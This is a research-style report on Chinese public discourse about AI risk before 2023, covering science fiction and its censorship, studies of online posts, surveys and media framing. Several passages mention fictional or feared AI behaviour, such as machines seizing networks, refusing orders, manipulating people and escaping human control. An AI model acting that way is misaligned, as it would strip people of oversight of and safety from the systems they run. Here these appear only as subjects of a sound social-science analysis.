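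The novel has circulated online since at least the early 2000s but has never been officially published in print. Imbach (2024), in *Network Fantasies*, considers a book edition very unlikely in Liu's lifetime because the subject is sensitive and the novel invents an "alternate China". She does not cite an order banning it. A publisher might also have turned it down in 1989 for ordinary reasons. Xiao offered his first novel to seven or eight publishers after finishing it in 2001, and none took it. But commercial caution is a weaker explanation after 2010, when Liu's name alone would have sold the book.

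Comparison with other works suggests that the politics stopped it, and not the runaway minds.

| Work | Threat from technology | Sensitive politics | How it appeared on the mainland |
|---|---|---|---|
| *China 2185* (1989) | Copied minds seize the network | Mao's revival; an elected government | Online only |
| "Song of Life" (1995) | Robots that want to survive | None obvious | Magazine |
| *Ant Life* (2007) | A substance that makes people unselfish | The Cultural Revolution | Book |
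| *The Three-Body Problem* (2008) | Advanced aliens | Mao; the Cultural Revolution | Book, without Mao's name |
| *The Wandering Earth* (2019) | A computer abandons the Earth | None obvious | State-backed film |

Song found that the published text of *The Three-Body Problem* no longer contained Mao's name, and that a scene of Red Guards humiliating a scientist, which opens the online version, came later in the printed one. The published text still included the possible destruction of humanity.

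Wang Jinkang's *Ant Life* was published even though it deals directly with the Cultural Revolution. Its hero extracts a substance from ants that makes them unselfish and sprays it on a village. The villagers become kind and hard-working, but they need someone to direct them, and eventually they kill members of other groups like their own. A character concludes that no mechanism can reliably keep producing rulers who are always good and selfless. The novel has no AI, but the same objection applies to Bostrom's "singleton" and to any proposal to fix a machine's values permanently. A writer could criticise Maoist utopianism in print by setting it in one village, but apparently could not publish a story that brought Mao himself back to life.

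### Official encouragement for science fiction

The state has sometimes opposed science fiction. *1980年代前期中國科幻小說的轉型* (Zhan 2014) describes how a boom in Chinese science fiction collapsed after the campaign against "spiritual pollution" began in 1983. Imbach adds that Qian Xuesen, the father of China's missile programme, was among those who accused the genre of spreading unscientific ideas. More recently, officials have tried to curb time-travel stories, in which characters can interfere with history.

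On 7 August 2020 the China Film Administration and the China Association for Science and Technology issued a guideline to promote science fiction films. According to China Daily's *China to further promote development of sci-fi films* (2020), its ten measures covered production, special effects and screening, and the two bodies called the genre an important area of growth. They told filmmakers to look for scripts in science fiction literature, comics and video games, and asked for films that express Chinese values and spread scientific thinking.

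Guangming Daily (2020), a Party newspaper, explained the guideline that October. Schools would receive recommendations of good science fiction films, and the industry would get tax relief and loans. The newspaper saw the films as a long-term way to stimulate young people's imaginations and train scientific talent. It named *Interstellar*, *Inception* and *The Matrix* as examples of films honoured at the Oscars. In *The Matrix*, machines have conquered humanity and keep people unconscious as a source of power.

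The reports present the guideline as a policy for industry and education and do not mention runaway machines, so it does not amount to official endorsement of concern about AI. At a forum in Zhengzhou seven weeks later, Han Song chaired a discussion with Chen Qiufan and others about how to tell Chinese science fiction stories through Eastern philosophy. Zhengzhou Evening News described the genre as a new channel for promoting the Chinese spirit and conveying Chinese strength. Still, officials wanted more scripts based on this literature, in which machines often turn on people, and they did not exclude that theme.

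### Games and Bilibili

Chinese games used the theme too. In *Girls' Frontline* (少女前线), a mobile game that a Shanghai studio released in May 2016, an AI takes control of a company's military androids, which turn on humans. In *Punishing: Gray Raven* (战双帕弥什), released in December 2019, a virus makes machines attack humanity and drives the survivors into space. Commercial games in China need a publication licence, so officials had to approve these stories.

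Both games make the danger less disturbing by letting the player command friendly androids or part-mechanical soldiers against hostile ones. The player has little reason to ask whether the friendly ones might also stop obeying. *Universal Paperclips*, an American browser game from 2017, is much closer to Bostrom's ideas because it is based on his thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The player is the AI and succeeds by turning the whole universe into paperclips.

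Bilibili's role before 2023 is harder to establish. The view count on an old video is a running total, so it combines views from 2019 or 2021 with those from after ChatGPT made the subject popular. The comments that scroll across the picture are more useful, because the site records when each was posted. A researcher could use them to compare reactions to the same video before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

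What viewers learned would also depend on which idea a video presented. Viewers of a video about the paperclip machine would learn that a harmless goal can have terrible results. Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from an American forum in 2010, is more of a horror story, about a future superintelligence that punishes everyone who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. Someone could enjoy a video about it without learning why engineers might fail to control a machine.

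### Shelter for a warning, or a reason to ignore it

Chinese science fiction writers have sometimes been able to say things that other writers could not. In a 2016 article, Song argues that Han Song's fiction represents realities that are "invisible" in mainstream literature. He quotes the writer Fei Dao, who in 2010 compared the genre to a lonely army lying in ambush on a wasteland that few people cared about. Zhang Ran's 2012 story "Ether" (以太), for example, deals with censorship, a subject that would have been much riskier in a newspaper column. Plan Magazine's *Chinese Sci-Fi Comes of Age in the Xi Era* describes the story's secret gatherings, where people sit in a circle and write on one another's palms to avoid censorship.

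Novelists writing about runaway AI had little need for the protection of fiction, though turning the argument into a story gained them a larger audience. By 2018 readers could find open discussion of the danger in Wenhui Bao, in a journal of the national scientists' association and in the full text of Hawking's speech. Zhao Tingyang wrote about the end of humanity under his own name.

The opposite reading, that the label "science fiction" helped people dismiss the warning, has more direct support. William Wang treated singularity theory's origin with the novelist Vernor Vinge as a point against it. The Boao Forum's 2017 summary described the replacement of humans by AI as something that happens only in science fiction films. Both used the genre's name instead of an argument about what machines could do. Fiction made the warning easier to dismiss by giving its machines rage, loneliness or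 a wish for revenge, since researchers could truthfully say that no program had these feelings.

Some people took the idea seriously despite the label. Jiang Xiaoyuan, one of the most alarmed participants in the Chinese debate, is also a film critic who published a guide to science fiction cinema in 2015. Liu Cixin's fiction gave him an audience of investors for his argument about wheat. People like them used stories to think through a danger that nobody could yet observe. Most of the 100 million ticket buyers probably fell somewhere in between. The film introduced them to the idea that a computer might one day refuse an order, but it also showed a man setting the computer on fire.

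## How common the worry was: counts of posts and surveys

*Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (2021) is the best attempt to measure worry about AI in Chinese online writing. Yishu Mao, of the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science in Berlin, and Kristin Shi-Kupfer, of the University of Trier, classified several hundred posts from WeChat and Zhihu and found fears for humanity on both platforms. One of their key percentages looks like a misprint. Surveys from before 2023 differ widely. In one, 9% of Chinese respondents expected AI to do mostly harm, and in another, 68% thought strong AI would put human existence at risk.

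### How the count worked

Mao and Shi-Kupfer searched WeChat public accounts and Zhihu for "AI ethics" and "AI morality" up to the end of 2020. They used the search engine Sogou for WeChat, and Baidu and later Sogou for Zhihu. The earliest results on both platforms date from the last week of November 2014.

Sogou returned 1,173 WeChat posts, of which 395 articles remained after the removal of duplicates, advertisements for books and events, plain news reports and posts with only sound, video or pictures. The Zhihu search found 1,123 threads, each a question with three answers. After the removal of duplicates, one-sentence questions and threads whose answers were too few, too short or irrelevant, 372 answers to 124 questions remained.

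They then read every text and recorded who wrote it, which foreign sources it cited, whether it presented AI as risky or beneficial, and up to three reasons for that judgement. They compared their records for 20 items from each platform, then apparently took one platform each. A small difference between WeChat and Zhihu may therefore only reflect how the two readers judged the texts.

| Type of author | WeChat | Zhihu |
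|---|---|---|
| Academics | 47.1% | 14.0% |
| Technology industry | 18.0% | 16.1% |
| Media | 18.2% | 3.2% |
| General public | 6.3% | 65.3% |
| Government-linked bodies and state media | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| Others | 4.3% | not given |

Zeng Yi was among the most prolific academics on WeChat, and Tencent's research institute published more than any other account. The "General public" row includes anonymous users, so some of its Zhihu writers may have been engineers who didn't mention their jobs.

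The WeChat authors often cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Harari's *Homo Deus*, so the translations had reached people who wrote for others. They cited Asimov's laws of robotics more than any other set of principles. Junhua Zhu found that academic papers also cited Asimov's laws more often than the Chinese government's principles. Zhihu users seldom cited foreign scholarship. They were more likely to mention the films *The Matrix* and *Upgrade* or the television series *Black Mirror*, mostly to express concerns, especially about AI's threat to humanity.

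### More risk than benefit

| Overall judgement of AI | WeChat | Zhihu |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 27.1% | 38.7% |
| Neutral | 37.7% | 35.5% |
| Beneficial | 7.1% | 19.4% |
| No judgement | 28.1% | 6.5% |

Texts that stressed risk outnumbered those that stressed benefit by nearly four to one on WeChat and two to one on Zhihu. But "risk" here covers everything from biased hiring software to extinction, and people who write about the ethics of a technology usually do so because they see a problem with it.

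"Neutral" also covers a wide range of views. Many Zhihu users in this group trusted people to steer AI's development, often because they distinguished existing weak AI from strong AI. Others thought the technology was inevitable. One user wrote in 2014 that he was not afraid, since human civilisation would probably have to move from carbon to silicon to survive across light years. He accepted the replacement of human bodies, an outcome that frightened other writers.

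Nearly two-thirds of the WeChat articles made recommendations, most often for laws and standards. Only 14.2% of the Zhihu answers made any, and the most common was that people should adapt. One user, for example, advised readers to learn some programming, which is more relevant to keeping a job than to superintelligence risk.

### A percentage that does not fit

Mao and Shi-Kupfer sorted the concerns into nine categories. The category closest to extreme risk, "concerns for humanity", accounts for 10.3% of concerns on WeChat and 9.1% on Zhihu. It includes the fear that AI will surpass people and threaten the human race, a fear they found particularly common on Zhihu before 2018.

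The Zhihu figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The paper concludes that Zhihu users emphasized the future of humanity more than WeChat authors did, and Mao (2022) repeated this in a summary under the same title, but the share was 9.1% on Zhihu and 10.3% on WeChat. The paper also ranks jobs second on Zhihu, with 11.7%, but doesn't name the concern that came first. The text gives shares for eight of the nine categories. These add up to 90.7% on WeChat but only 53.6% on Zhihu. If the nine shares are meant to total 100%, the remaining category, which the paper never discusses, would contain almost half of all concerns on Zhihu.

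A missing digit would explain all this. If the correct figure were 49.1% rather than 9.1%, concerns for humanity would come first on Zhihu, as the conclusion implies, and the eight shares would add up to 93.6%. The higher figure would also fit the paper's finding that 65.3% of Zhihu answers discussed AI in general or philosophical terms. This is a guess, and anyone relying on the number would need to check it against the data, which the authors offer on request.

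### Which way the other flaws push

The "concerns for humanity" category includes fear of extinction, but also worries that AI will isolate people from one another or that hospitals and schools will lose the human touch. Its share therefore overstates concern about extreme risk, even if the percentage is correct. If half of the WeChat concerns in the category were about these other problems, the share for extreme risk would fall to about 5%.

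Concerns about human autonomy made up 9.4% of the total on Zhihu. Mao and Shi-Kupfer write that these often involved a self-conscious strong AI that could manipulate people. That is a form of losing control, but they counted it separately, so their figure for loss of control leaves it out. Adding the two categories gives 18.5%, which overestimates this worry because both categories include other concerns.

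The search returned only texts that mentioned ethics or morality, so it would have missed a thread titled "Will superintelligence destroy us?" that mentioned neither, along with most articles about "AI threat theory" or the singularity. The study therefore probably understates extreme risk as a share of all writing about AI's dangers. But it also leaves out the many articles about AI products, investment and research that never mention a danger, so it overstates extreme risk as a share of all writing about AI.

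Mao and Shi-Kupfer also removed short answers and videos. The Phoenix reader's comment about pulling AlphaGo's plug would probably have been too short to include. Such jokes and quick expressions of fear make up much of what ordinary users write, and a study of longer texts will mostly miss them.

The counts also leave out posts that had already been deleted. Suppose that a sample contains 100 surviving concerns and 10 of them, or 10%, are about humanity. If platforms had deleted another 20 concerns, all about police surveillance, the original share was 10 in 120, or 8%. If all 20 were about humanity, the original share was 30 in 120, or 25%. Deletions can therefore make the worry look slightly more common than it was, or much less common.

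The totals also don't show changes over time. On Zhihu, fears of AI surpassing people were most common before 2018, so a single figure for 2014–2020 is probably too low for the AlphaGo years and too high for later ones. On WeChat, a surge in academic papers about medical AI in 2020 made other concerns look smaller.

Finally, the study counts texts, not readers. The 2015 translation of Urban's essay, if the search found it at all, would count once, the same as a conference paper with fifty readers. The total of 1,173 WeChat posts has the same limitation. Because a search engine returns only some of the posts that exist, the total also doesn't establish that hardly anyone wrote about AI ethics on a platform with about 8.5 million public accounts.

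### What people searched for

Searches give a better idea of when the wider public became interested. *中国人工智能社会认知与应用需求研究报告* (2018), by Chen Yubo's team at Tsinghua University, tracks Baidu searches for "artificial intelligence" and related phrases from January 2014 to June 2017. Searches stayed flat until February 2016, apart from a peak in May 2014, when Microsoft tested its Chinese chatbot Xiaoice. They rose steeply from March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

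The team reported no comparable rise after Hawking's BBC interview in December 2014 or the translation of Urban's essay two months later. This suggests that the essay, though popular on WeChat, did not stir as much general curiosity about AI as AlphaGo did. However, its readers had less need to search for the subject after reading a long essay about it, and might have typed "singularity" instead.

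A rise in searches for AI does not show that people feared it more. By June 2017, 82.7% of these searches were for AI alone, and another 12.7% combined it with words such as "stocks", "companies" or "technology". The remaining 4.6% included words such as "film" and "exam". Some of those people were probably looking for Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.*, whose Chinese title is "Artificial Intelligence". The team mentions searches for the drawbacks of AI but gives no separate count of them.

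### Three surveys, three questions

Surveys can reach people who never post, but those from before ChatGPT seldom asked directly about extreme risk. Researchers asked more practical questions, such as whether people would ride in a driverless car. In a Fudan University survey with 625 questionnaires, about 62% of respondents said they were willing to do so (Cao, 2018, *New report on driverless cars released*, China Daily). Three other surveys came closer to the subject of extreme risk.

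| When | Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 738 members of an online panel | Four statements about AI's effects, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) | Average of 3.22 |
| 2019 | More than 3,700 people in face-to-face interviews | Whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in the next 20 years | 59% help, 9% harm |
| May–July 2021 | 1,032 people, many recruited through WeChat | Whether strong AI poses an existential risk | 68% yes |

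Only two of the four statements in the 2017 average describe a danger: that AI would threaten human society, and that it would challenge society's continuity. An enthusiast could agree with the other two, that AI would affect future generations and change living standards. The average could therefore appear to show mild concern even if respondents doubted the dangers. If they gave the latter two statements an average of 4, they must have given the two about danger an average of only 2.44, which is closer to disagreement. The same people gave AI's benefits an average of 3.90.

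Respondents supported regulation even more strongly, averaging 4.01 on a set of statements that included a call for an international treaty to manage AI's development. People can want rules for a technology they like, so this is not evidence of fear either.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the media affected these opinions. After allowing for differences such as age and education, people who followed AI on WeChat or television saw somewhat more benefit in it, and newspaper readers somewhat less. But following AI on WeChat, television or Weibo, or in newspapers, was not significantly linked to how much risk people saw in it. William Wang had complained in 2015 that a WeChat essay was alarming the public. In late 2017, people who followed AI on WeChat were not noticeably more worried than others, although a survey taken at one time cannot show how any single article affected its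 readers.

### Why China looked so optimistic

The 2019 figures come from the World Risk Poll, which the Lloyd's Register Foundation and the polling company Gallup carried out in 142 countries. Its random sampling makes it the best of the three surveys for estimating public opinion. Neudert, Knuutila and Howard (2020), in *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making*, singled China out as unusually optimistic. By comparison, 47% of respondents in North America and 43% in Europe expected mostly harm. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms*, a follow-up poll in 2021 found similar optimism across East Asia, where 13% expected mostly harm.

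Jeffrey Ding doubted that the gap was as large as it looked. In *Artificial Challenged Intelligence*, published in his ChinAI newsletter, he pointed out that the interviewers left out Xinjiang and Tibet and that 20% of Chinese respondents answered "don't know", compared with very few Americans. Willingness to give that answer varies between cultures, which makes comparisons harder. He also cited another poll, in which 77% of Americans felt positive about AI's effects over the next ten years. But even if every Chinese respondent who answered "don't know" had privately expected harm, the total expecting harm would have been 29%, still well below the North American figure.

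The main article Ding featured that week suggests another reason for the lack of fear, which is that people who laughed at AI's mistakes had little reason to expect it to take over the world. The article was a collection of AI failures by a Chinese humour blogger with more than 30 million Weibo followers, and it passed WeChat's display limit of 100,000 reads. In one example, a traffic camera mistook a face on a bus advertisement for a lawbreaker. The title played on 人工智障 ("artificial challenged intelligence" in Ding's translation), a mocking twist on the Chinese term for AI.

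Mao and Shi-Kupfer argue that the anxiety they found online contradicts the common view that Chinese people are optimistic about digital technology. The posts they studied cannot refute the results of a random survey of the population, because they came from people who had chosen to write about AI ethics. The online anxiety and the wider optimism can both be true if most people expected AI to help, while a smaller group worried about it and wrote about it much more.

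### Zeng and Sun's 68%

The highest figure comes from the only survey of the three that asked directly about existential risk. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) was published after ChatGPT's release, but its answers were collected between 18 May and 14 July 2021. Zeng Yi's team spread the questionnaire through WeChat and invited experts through professional societies, with help from Huang Tiejun. About 29% of respondents worked in AI research or development and another 27% in other natural sciences. The sample therefore represents educated people interested in AI better than it represents the country.

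The survey used "strong AI" to cover both human-level AI and superintelligence. It found that 68.41% of respondents thought strong AI would pose an existential risk to humanity, but 77.13% thought people should develop it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45.5% held both views. Both shares were slightly higher among respondents with honours from the professional societies or from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, at 72% and 79%.

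One explanation is that the question about risk did not cover how likely the danger was or when it might arrive, so someone who saw a 1% chance of extinction in 2150 could answer yes and still think the benefits worth it. The survey also left "existential risk" undefined, though it defined other terms. Most respondents did not expect strong AI within ten years, and many did not expect it before 2050. Only about 5% of the honoured experts thought AI could adapt to its surroundings as well as a human by 2030, while 21% thought it would reach at most the level of a fruit fly.

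The recruitment method probably also raised the figure, because people already worried about AI had more reason to open and share a link from Zeng's team. The large number of AI specialists lowered it, since they were less likely than other respondents to see an existential risk. Scholars in the humanities and social sciences were the least keen on developing strong AI, though 64% still favoured it.

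The written answers are better evidence that loss of control was a familiar idea. When Zeng and Sun asked people to describe the risks in their own words, the most common answer was that strong AI would be uncontrollable. Some of these respondents also mentioned the destruction of humanity. Many others wrote about unemployment and inequality, and some about machines that would enslave or replace people. However, earlier questions about existential risk may have put the subject in their minds.

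The results of this survey and the World Risk Poll are compatible, because a person could expect AI to help China over the next twenty years and also believe that a much more capable machine might one day threaten everyone. Neither the 9% nor the 68% measures the share of Chinese people who were actively worried about superintelligence.

In April 2024, well after ChatGPT's release, 1,028 students at Peking and Tsinghua universities answered a survey about AI. Only 17% agreed that it might threaten the existence of the human race, and 64% disagreed. They ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. These results are not evidence that worry fell after ChatGPT's release, because the questions differed. Zeng and Sun had asked about the risk from strong AI, whereas the students were judging AI in general, and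 only half of them expected it ever to become more intelligent than people.

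## Jobs and national competition as the main frames

Most Chinese articles about AI had little to do with its dangers. *Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?* (Zeng, Chan and Schäfer, 2020) analysed 140,000 articles from 2015 to 2018 on WeChat public accounts and People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's main newspaper. Coverage on the two platforms was surprisingly similar, although the researchers had expected WeChat authors to challenge the official view of AI. Companies and government agencies dominated both, and the main subject was AI's economic potential. The tone was strongly positive, with little critical debate.

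Zhihu users were also interested in the economic side of AI, but they wrote more about whether machines would take people's jobs.

### What a topic model can miss

A topic model is a program that finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same articles, without a preset list of subjects. It then estimates how much of each article belongs to each group, and researchers read the word lists to decide what each group is about.

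Zeng and colleagues tried models with 10 to 80 topics and combined related topics into frames. A frame is the angle from which a text presents an issue, such as economic gain, job loss or danger to humanity. For example, if a model assigns 30% of an article to investment and 25% to new products, and both topics belong to an economic frame, that frame makes up 55% of the article. A frame's overall share is its average share across all the articles. The socio-ethical frame has no share for People's Daily Online because the researchers found no prevalent socio-ethical topic there.

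The website may still have mentioned ethics. In a model with 80 topics, the average topic takes up 1.25% of the text, so a much rarer subject will probably not get its own topic. If one article in 500 had discussed superintelligence, the model could easily have had no topic for it. That would still be 280 articles, compared with 395 in Mao and Shi-Kupfer's whole WeChat sample.

To measure tone, the researchers divided the number of positive words by the number of negative words plus one, so an article with 20 positive words and 4 negative ones scores 4. This ratio is a reasonable way to compare thousands of news items, but it can misrepresent the tone of an argument. For example, a warning that a brilliant, powerful machine will succeed in outwitting people may contain more positive words than negative ones.

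Mao and Shi-Kupfer found far more risk than benefit in WeChat articles, mainly because they searched only for texts about AI ethics. Their search returned 1,173 posts, less than 1% as many as the 140,000 articles that Zeng and colleagues collected about AI in general. The comparison is rough because the two collections cover different years and neither is complete, but it suggests that worried authors were a small minority in a large and generally positive discussion.

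Official pressure may explain some of the positive tone. The 2017 national plan required officials to publicise AI's achievements, and Mao and Shi-Kupfer note that the authorities also guide social media covertly, partly through paid commentators. But technology companies had their own reasons to praise AI. Meng (2021) argues in *This is China's Sputnik moment* that the logic of international capital and the logic of a state focused on development converged in Chinese talk about AI. If companies and officials both wanted positive coverage, AI content on WeChat could resemble that on the Party's website even without official orders.

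Some critical articles did appear. The China Story's *Arguing with Robots* describes an op-ed that blamed the algorithm of Toutiao, a news app with 120 million daily users, for filling the app with clickbait and scantily dressed models. The algorithm learned from readers' clicks, so it could also show them fewer articles praising Xi Jinping. Official media therefore had both moral and political reasons to dislike it.

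### Who will own the machines?

Mao and Shi-Kupfer read their posts individually, which lets them separate talk about jobs from talk about economic growth.

| Measure | WeChat | Zhihu |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that discussed AI in the context of labour | 4% | 16.4% |
| Employment, as a share of all concerns | 8% | 11.7% |
| Inequality and the digital divide, as a share of all concerns | 8.7% | 9.4% |
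| Texts that hoped people and AI would complement each other | 2% | 11.3% |

The first row amounts to about 16 WeChat articles and 61 Zhihu answers. Labour was the most common specific context on Zhihu but the least common of those listed for WeChat.

The difference between the platforms probably reflects who was writing. Nearly half of the WeChat authors were academics, and unemployment ranked only eighth among the concerns that Junhua Zhu counted in Chinese academic papers. Zhihu had many students and technology workers, who had reason to worry about their own careers.

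Many Zhihu users weighed the harm to particular workers against the "progress of society", which they mostly saw as good. Some hoped that machines would take over tedious work and free people for creative activities or leisure. Others thought teachers would keep their jobs because education depends on human contact. One user wrote in 2020 that AI would benefit humanity as a whole but concentrate wealth among fewer and fewer people. He asked whether people who lost their jobs to robots would really have higher incomes.

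Marxist theory often came up in these discussions. One answer from 2019 used it to predict how far AI would develop. Its author reasoned that if machines replaced workers, the workers would have no wages to spend and the machines' owners would have no customers. Capitalists would therefore keep AI at a level "not too high or too low". Without capitalists, the author argued, everyone could own the machines together, the machines would make enough for all, and people would work only because they wanted to.

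The argument's weak point is its assumption that capitalists would act together. A factory owner who replaces his workers with machines saves all their wages but loses only the small share of his sales that came from them. Each owner therefore has a reason to automate, even if all of them would be better off holding back. Urban had described a similar problem among companies racing to build superintelligence.

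If the author was right, capitalism would reduce extreme risk by stopping AI from becoming too capable, and common ownership would remove that limit. By contrast, Yuan, the Marxist scholar who published a rebuttal of fears about AI in 2021, expected socialism to be the safer system. The Zhihu author also suggested that the body managing the commonly owned economy could be elected or "run directly by artificial intelligence". The author presented this as part of the happy ending, although people worried about loss of control would see handing the economy to a machine as the danger itself.

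### Forecasts of job loss

Famous people made striking public predictions about work, such as Kai-Fu Lee's forecast that half of all workers would lose their jobs and Harari's prediction of a "useless class". *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) quotes a passage in which Lee says that repetitive office jobs may be more at risk than manual jobs that need dexterity, or work that needs compassion and creativity. Many of Zhihu's educated users would have recognised their own jobs as repetitive office work.

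A forecast like Lee's was easier to discuss than superintelligence because it came with a number and readers could apply it to their own work. But such numbers are less precise than they look. A machine may be able to do half the tasks in an office without half the staff losing their jobs, because employers may rearrange the work or find that people are cheaper.

By 2020, journalists were also writing about workers who kept their jobs but were managed by software. Sixth Tone describes a People Magazine investigation of food delivery riders who either risked their lives to meet deadlines set by an algorithm or paid fines. The phrase "trapped in the system" came from that investigation. Another investigation, "My Boss Isn't Human", examined automated monitoring in factories and offices.

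These workers had lost control of their time to a system they could not understand or challenge. This was a loss of control in the everyday sense, but the delivery companies could still change the algorithm whenever they liked. *Scrutinizing Algorithms* (Ji, Kuai and Zamith, 2024) examined 23 Chinese investigations of AI and algorithms from 2019 to 2023 and found that journalists criticised technology companies and called for urgent regulation, while presenting the state as the public's protector. A story about an overworked rider suited this approach because there was a company to blame and a problem that officials could solve. Superintelligence would be harder to cover in this way because no company had built it.

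### Competition after the national plan

The 2017 national plan combined economic promise with competition. It set targets for the core AI industry of 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) describe Chinese AI policy since 2017 as a contest between growth and control, whose balance depends on how advanced China believes its technology is and how well its economy is doing.

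Comparisons with the United States became common. In July 2018 a report from Tsinghua University found that China's AI industry received the most funding in the world but lagged behind the United States in top talent. Tan Tieniu's lecture to the legislature that October was mostly about how to catch up.

Talk of competition also drew on older memories. The Ideas Letter's *The People's Republic of Techno-Optimists* mentions a saying, inspired by Stalin and taught to Chinese schoolchildren, that those who are backward will be beaten. Lin Longnian made the same argument on the 2017 Shanghai panel, just after giving even odds that AI would wipe out humanity. He saw competition as a reason to accept that danger.

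It is less clear how much the wider public thought in these terms. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024) found that Weibo discussions of chatbots and voice assistants tended to be abstract and strategic, and often concerned the development of the industry. The paper suggests that government policy and the mainstream media explain this, and that they may also have made Chinese users more positive than Americans, but it did not test either explanation directly. On Zhihu, Mao and Shi-Kupfer found almost no discussion of military AI, which suggests that few users in their sample were thinking about an arms race.

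### Did these subjects crowd out extreme risk?

Extreme risk may always have been the subject of only a small share of articles, so its small share does not show that other subjects crowded it out. Crowding out requires talk of extreme risk to fall as talk of jobs, growth or competition rises, and even a falling share can mislead. Suppose Chinese websites published 1,000 articles about AI in 2016, including 50 on extreme risk, and 5,000 in 2018, including 100 on extreme risk. The share fell from 5% to 2%, but the number of articles on extreme risk doubled. Readers might have had more trouble noticing them, which is a milder effect than editors or writers dropping the subject.

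The timing in China is consistent with jobs and national competition crowding out fears of AI surpassing people, since those fears were most common on Zhihu before 2018 and the national AI plan appeared in July 2017. Mao and Shi-Kupfer quote Zhihu answers about ownership and lost income from 2019 and 2020. But they chose these answers as illustrations and give no yearly figures for either subject.

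Some speakers discussed jobs instead of superintelligence risk, as Lee had in Beijing when he turned from Hawking's warning to unemployment. Others discussed both. Jiang Xiaoyuan, on the Shanghai panel, included worry about jobs in a broader case against AI.

The decline on Zhihu also has simpler explanations. AlphaGo's matches had made people wonder what machines would surpass them at next, and that excitement was bound to fade after the last match in May 2017. The AI products people used in the following years were narrow, and so were the problems they caused. In 2018, internet users criticised the company Megvii over a video of its system for monitoring schoolchildren's faces and emotions, and the Ministry of Education later said it intended to regulate AI in schools. During the pandemic, a family had to carry a 94-year-old woman to a bank and hold her in an awkward position for a face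 scan. Such stories gave people new reasons to worry about AI, but none involved superintelligence.

Concern about extreme risk also lacked organised advocates in China. Mao and Shi-Kupfer found no non-governmental organisation devoted to AI governance among the WeChat authors they studied. Companies and ministries, by contrast, had staff whose job was to publicise growth.

### The same years in English

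English-language coverage is a useful comparison because the Chinese government did not direct it. Imbrie and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 American news sources from 2012 to 2020. Of these, 125,567 mentioned AI, and only 2.6% of those used any of the four frames the team searched for. Many of the rest were business news.

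| Frame | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Year of highest share | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a competition | 1,702 | 2015 | 1.3% |
| A world without work | 688 | 2015 | 0.5% |
| An economic gold rush | 670 | 2018 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 2015 | 0.2% |

The "killer robots" frame is the closest to extreme risk. It is mainly about autonomous weapons, but its search terms included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity". Its share of articles and that of the "world without work" frame both fell after 2015, so worry about jobs is unlikely to have displaced it. Imbrie and colleagues note that the frame peaked when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was getting heavy publicity. This supports the idea that such a subject needs organised supporters.

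The killer robot frame appeared 96 times in 2020, twice its average of 48 times a year from 2012 to 2019. Its share fell because coverage of AI as a whole grew much faster. Based on the 2020 figures, about 56,000 articles on AI appeared that year, nearly half the total for 2012 to 2020.

Framing also varied greatly by type of publication. PR Newswire, which distributes company press releases, used the gold rush frame 208 times and the killer robots frame 27 times. The New York Times used the gold rush frame 7 times and the killer robots frame 121 times. A collection with many company announcements will therefore make the whole discussion look more optimistic. This may have happened with WeChat, where companies and other organisations run many of the public accounts.

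Studies also found an economic slant in coverage outside China. CAIS's *Factsheet 7 Media Coverage*, a German summary of studies from several countries, reports that coverage of AI was mostly positive and that the economic perspective was becoming more common, partly because journalists often relied on business sources. *A 'New Arms Race'?* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) compared 3,055 articles from the Washington Post and the South China Morning Post and found that the American paper was more critical, while the Hong Kong paper presented AI as a source of economic growth and global influence.

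Zeng and colleagues' collection could provide a better test for China, since they already compared changes in coverage with a timeline of government AI policies. A researcher could count the articles that mention superintelligence or loss of control each month. If accounts that published such articles before July 2017 then stopped and wrote more about industry, crowding out would be a good explanation. If they kept publishing them while the total number of AI articles grew, these topics had only become a smaller share of AI coverage. The American figures make this second outcome the better guess, but Chinese editors faced political pressures that American editors did not.

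## What was censored and what was left alone

Chinese censors focused mostly on subjects other than superintelligence. The largest study of what they delete found that they cared much more about protests than about criticism of the government, and a warning that AI may end humanity normally involves neither. In no well-known case before 2023 did officials ban an article or punish its author for warning that people might lose control of AI. But this is weak evidence of tolerance, because censorship often leaves no trace and many authors censor themselves.

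### Protests more than insults

For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts collected posts from 1,382 Chinese blog and forum sites in the first half of 2011. They automatically downloaded the posts before censors could delete them, then repeatedly checked whether each post was still online. This was possible because censors did most of their deleting by hand, usually within 24 hours. Censors often left a notice on the page, so the team could tell a deletion from a broken link.

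The team gathered 3.7 million posts on 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular online game, and analysed about 127,000 of them. Censors removed about 13% of posts overall. A topic's political sensitivity was a poor guide to what they would delete. They removed 24% of posts on the topics the team had expected to be most sensitive and 16% on those it had expected to be harmless.

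The team then found 87 bursts, when the number of posts on a topic rose suddenly, and identified the event behind each one. For every burst, it subtracted the share of posts that censors deleted at other times from the share they deleted during the burst. The difference averaged 27 percentage points for events with "collective action potential", which involved a protest or crowd, someone who had organised one before, or nationalist feeling of a kind that had led to protests. For government policies and other news, it was slightly below zero.

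Censors removed posts that supported the state at about the same rate as posts that attacked it. That rate was about 80% during three events of the first kind, including Ai Weiwei's arrest, and about 10% for posts about the one-child policy, corruption and food prices. One post that survived accused all of a city's officials of having mistresses.

Censors constantly deleted a lot of pornography and criticism of the censors. They heavily censored discussion of students throwing shoes at Fang Binxing, the designer of the Great Firewall, who later warned about AI himself.

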